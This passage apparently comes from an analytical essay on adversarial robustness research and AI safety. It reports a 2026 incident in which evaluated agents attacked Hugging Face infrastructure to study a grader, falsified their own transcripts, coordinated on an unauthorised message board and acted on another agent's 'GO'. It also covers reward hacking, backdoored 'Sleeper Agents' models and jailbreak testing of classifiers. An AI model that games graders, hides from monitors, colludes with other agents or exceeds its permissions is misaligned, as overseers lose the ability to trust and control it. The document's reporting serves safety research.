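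Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would also check how they had obtained each code. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's grader had no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

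METR's account is independent but limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. One of the main model's training runs had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing files, networks and tools, and these attempts became more common during the run. A model that refused every jailbreak could still have started the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, neither of which comes from adversarial training, attempts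 to compromise infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

Robustness still played some part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A message from an untrusted source changed what the agent did, as in a prompt injection. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

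The standards for testing defences apply even more clearly to OpenAI's monitors, which were not running on the evaluation in July. OpenAI tested its current system on records of agents that were not trying to evade it, and says it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. A fair test would give the agents a reason to hide from the monitor and measure how often it still caught them.

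### Adversarial training and hidden behaviour

Adversarial training was the most durable defence for image classifiers, but it corrects only the failures that trainers find with their own attacks. This weakness matters more for language models.

Suppose a model sabotages a program whenever the request contains a certain code word, and sometimes also when it contains a similar word. The trainers discover some of the similar words and penalise the sabotage. The model may stop sabotaging programs, or it may learn to sabotage them only when the request contains the exact code word. In both cases, every failure the trainers can see disappears and the training loss is equally low.

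In their 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. The experiments show that a model can look safer after adversarial training without being safer. They don't show that models develop hidden goals on their own, because the researchers planted the behaviour.

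Results against ordinary attacks are not much better. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including three that train a model on examples of attacks, and found that none of the 12 was robust.

### Classifiers around the model

Training separate classifiers to monitor a model has worked better than training the model itself to resist attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described such a system for Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The training data also included jailbreaks that another model had written, so this was partly adversarial training.

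Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a flaw in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier flagged it. The early version refused many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not seen in training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computation.

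*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that further testing of the same two-classifier design found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions in a new set. The paper describes three successors to the design. Its results table gives the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

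| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a stronger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

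The probe in the last system is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity while it writes. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger external classifier, and the system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

TSAIL also averaged logits in 2017, both to attack classifiers and to defend them. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so an attack that got past one was less likely to get past the other. The Tsinghua group had sought the same effect in image classifiers with its ensemble-diversity defence.

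The final drop in the table could be luck, because 198,000 attempts produced only one high-risk jailbreak, compared with the three to four expected at the first system's rate. The three newer systems together are better evidence. They had eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with roughly 19 expected at the first system's rate. But the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

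Anthropic partly avoided the two problems that *Position* describes. It defined harm narrowly, using a few questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a marking scheme for the answers. Instead of using a perturbation budget, it measured how many attempts and hours an attacker needed. The accuracy–strength curve in the group's 2019 benchmark was a similar measure.

This approach works because someone can write down in advance what the model must not reveal. Nobody has equally clear criteria for identifying deception or a badly learned goal. The classifiers also leave the model's goals unchanged and only limit what reaches the user.

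### Which skills fit which problems

Frontier model companies have hired robustness researchers. Milad Nasr is at OpenAI, and Carlini and Javier Rando are at Anthropic. Their recent papers are mostly about attacking and testing systems, so the companies probably value them for that skill. The hires are weaker evidence that robustness research was the best preparation, since able researchers often do well after changing subject.

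| | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Graders and monitors that a model may fool | Wrong goals and deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack methods | Good match: the 2023 attack transferred to closed chatbots, though gradients work less well on text | Plausible match: training searches for a grader's errors, but agents also exploit ordinary software | Poor match: in "Sleeper Agents", attacks during training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour |
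| Testing standards | Strong match: adapted attacks beat most of 12 defences | Good match, little tested: agents in July 2026 studied the grader and falsified transcripts | Partial match: a model can pass a test and still hide a behaviour |
| Worst-case training | Mixed: it failed in three defended models but helped to train Anthropic's classifiers | Unknown: no direct evidence | Can backfire, as in "Sleeper Agents" |
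| Researchers | Good match: OpenAI and Anthropic employ several | Little direct evidence | Early signs only: members of the Tsinghua group helped to build DeceptionBench |

### What Zhu, Dong and Tian have said

Jun Zhu and Yinpeng Dong are co-authors of the 2017 competition report, and therefore of its claim about AI safety. But the report has more than 20 authors and Google Brain organised the competition, so the claim may reflect the organisers' views more than Zhu's or Dong's. The claim is also about attackers who take control of a powerful system, and doesn't mention systems that pursue the wrong goals by themselves.

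Dong's current Tsinghua University page lists adversarial attack methods first among his representative works, but includes nothing about whether they helped with his later alignment work. Tian Tian, RealAI's chief executive, has argued that businesses won't use large models for serious work until they can trust them, which is a claim about demand. None of the three seems to have publicly discussed whether skill at fooling classifiers helps give a model the right goals.
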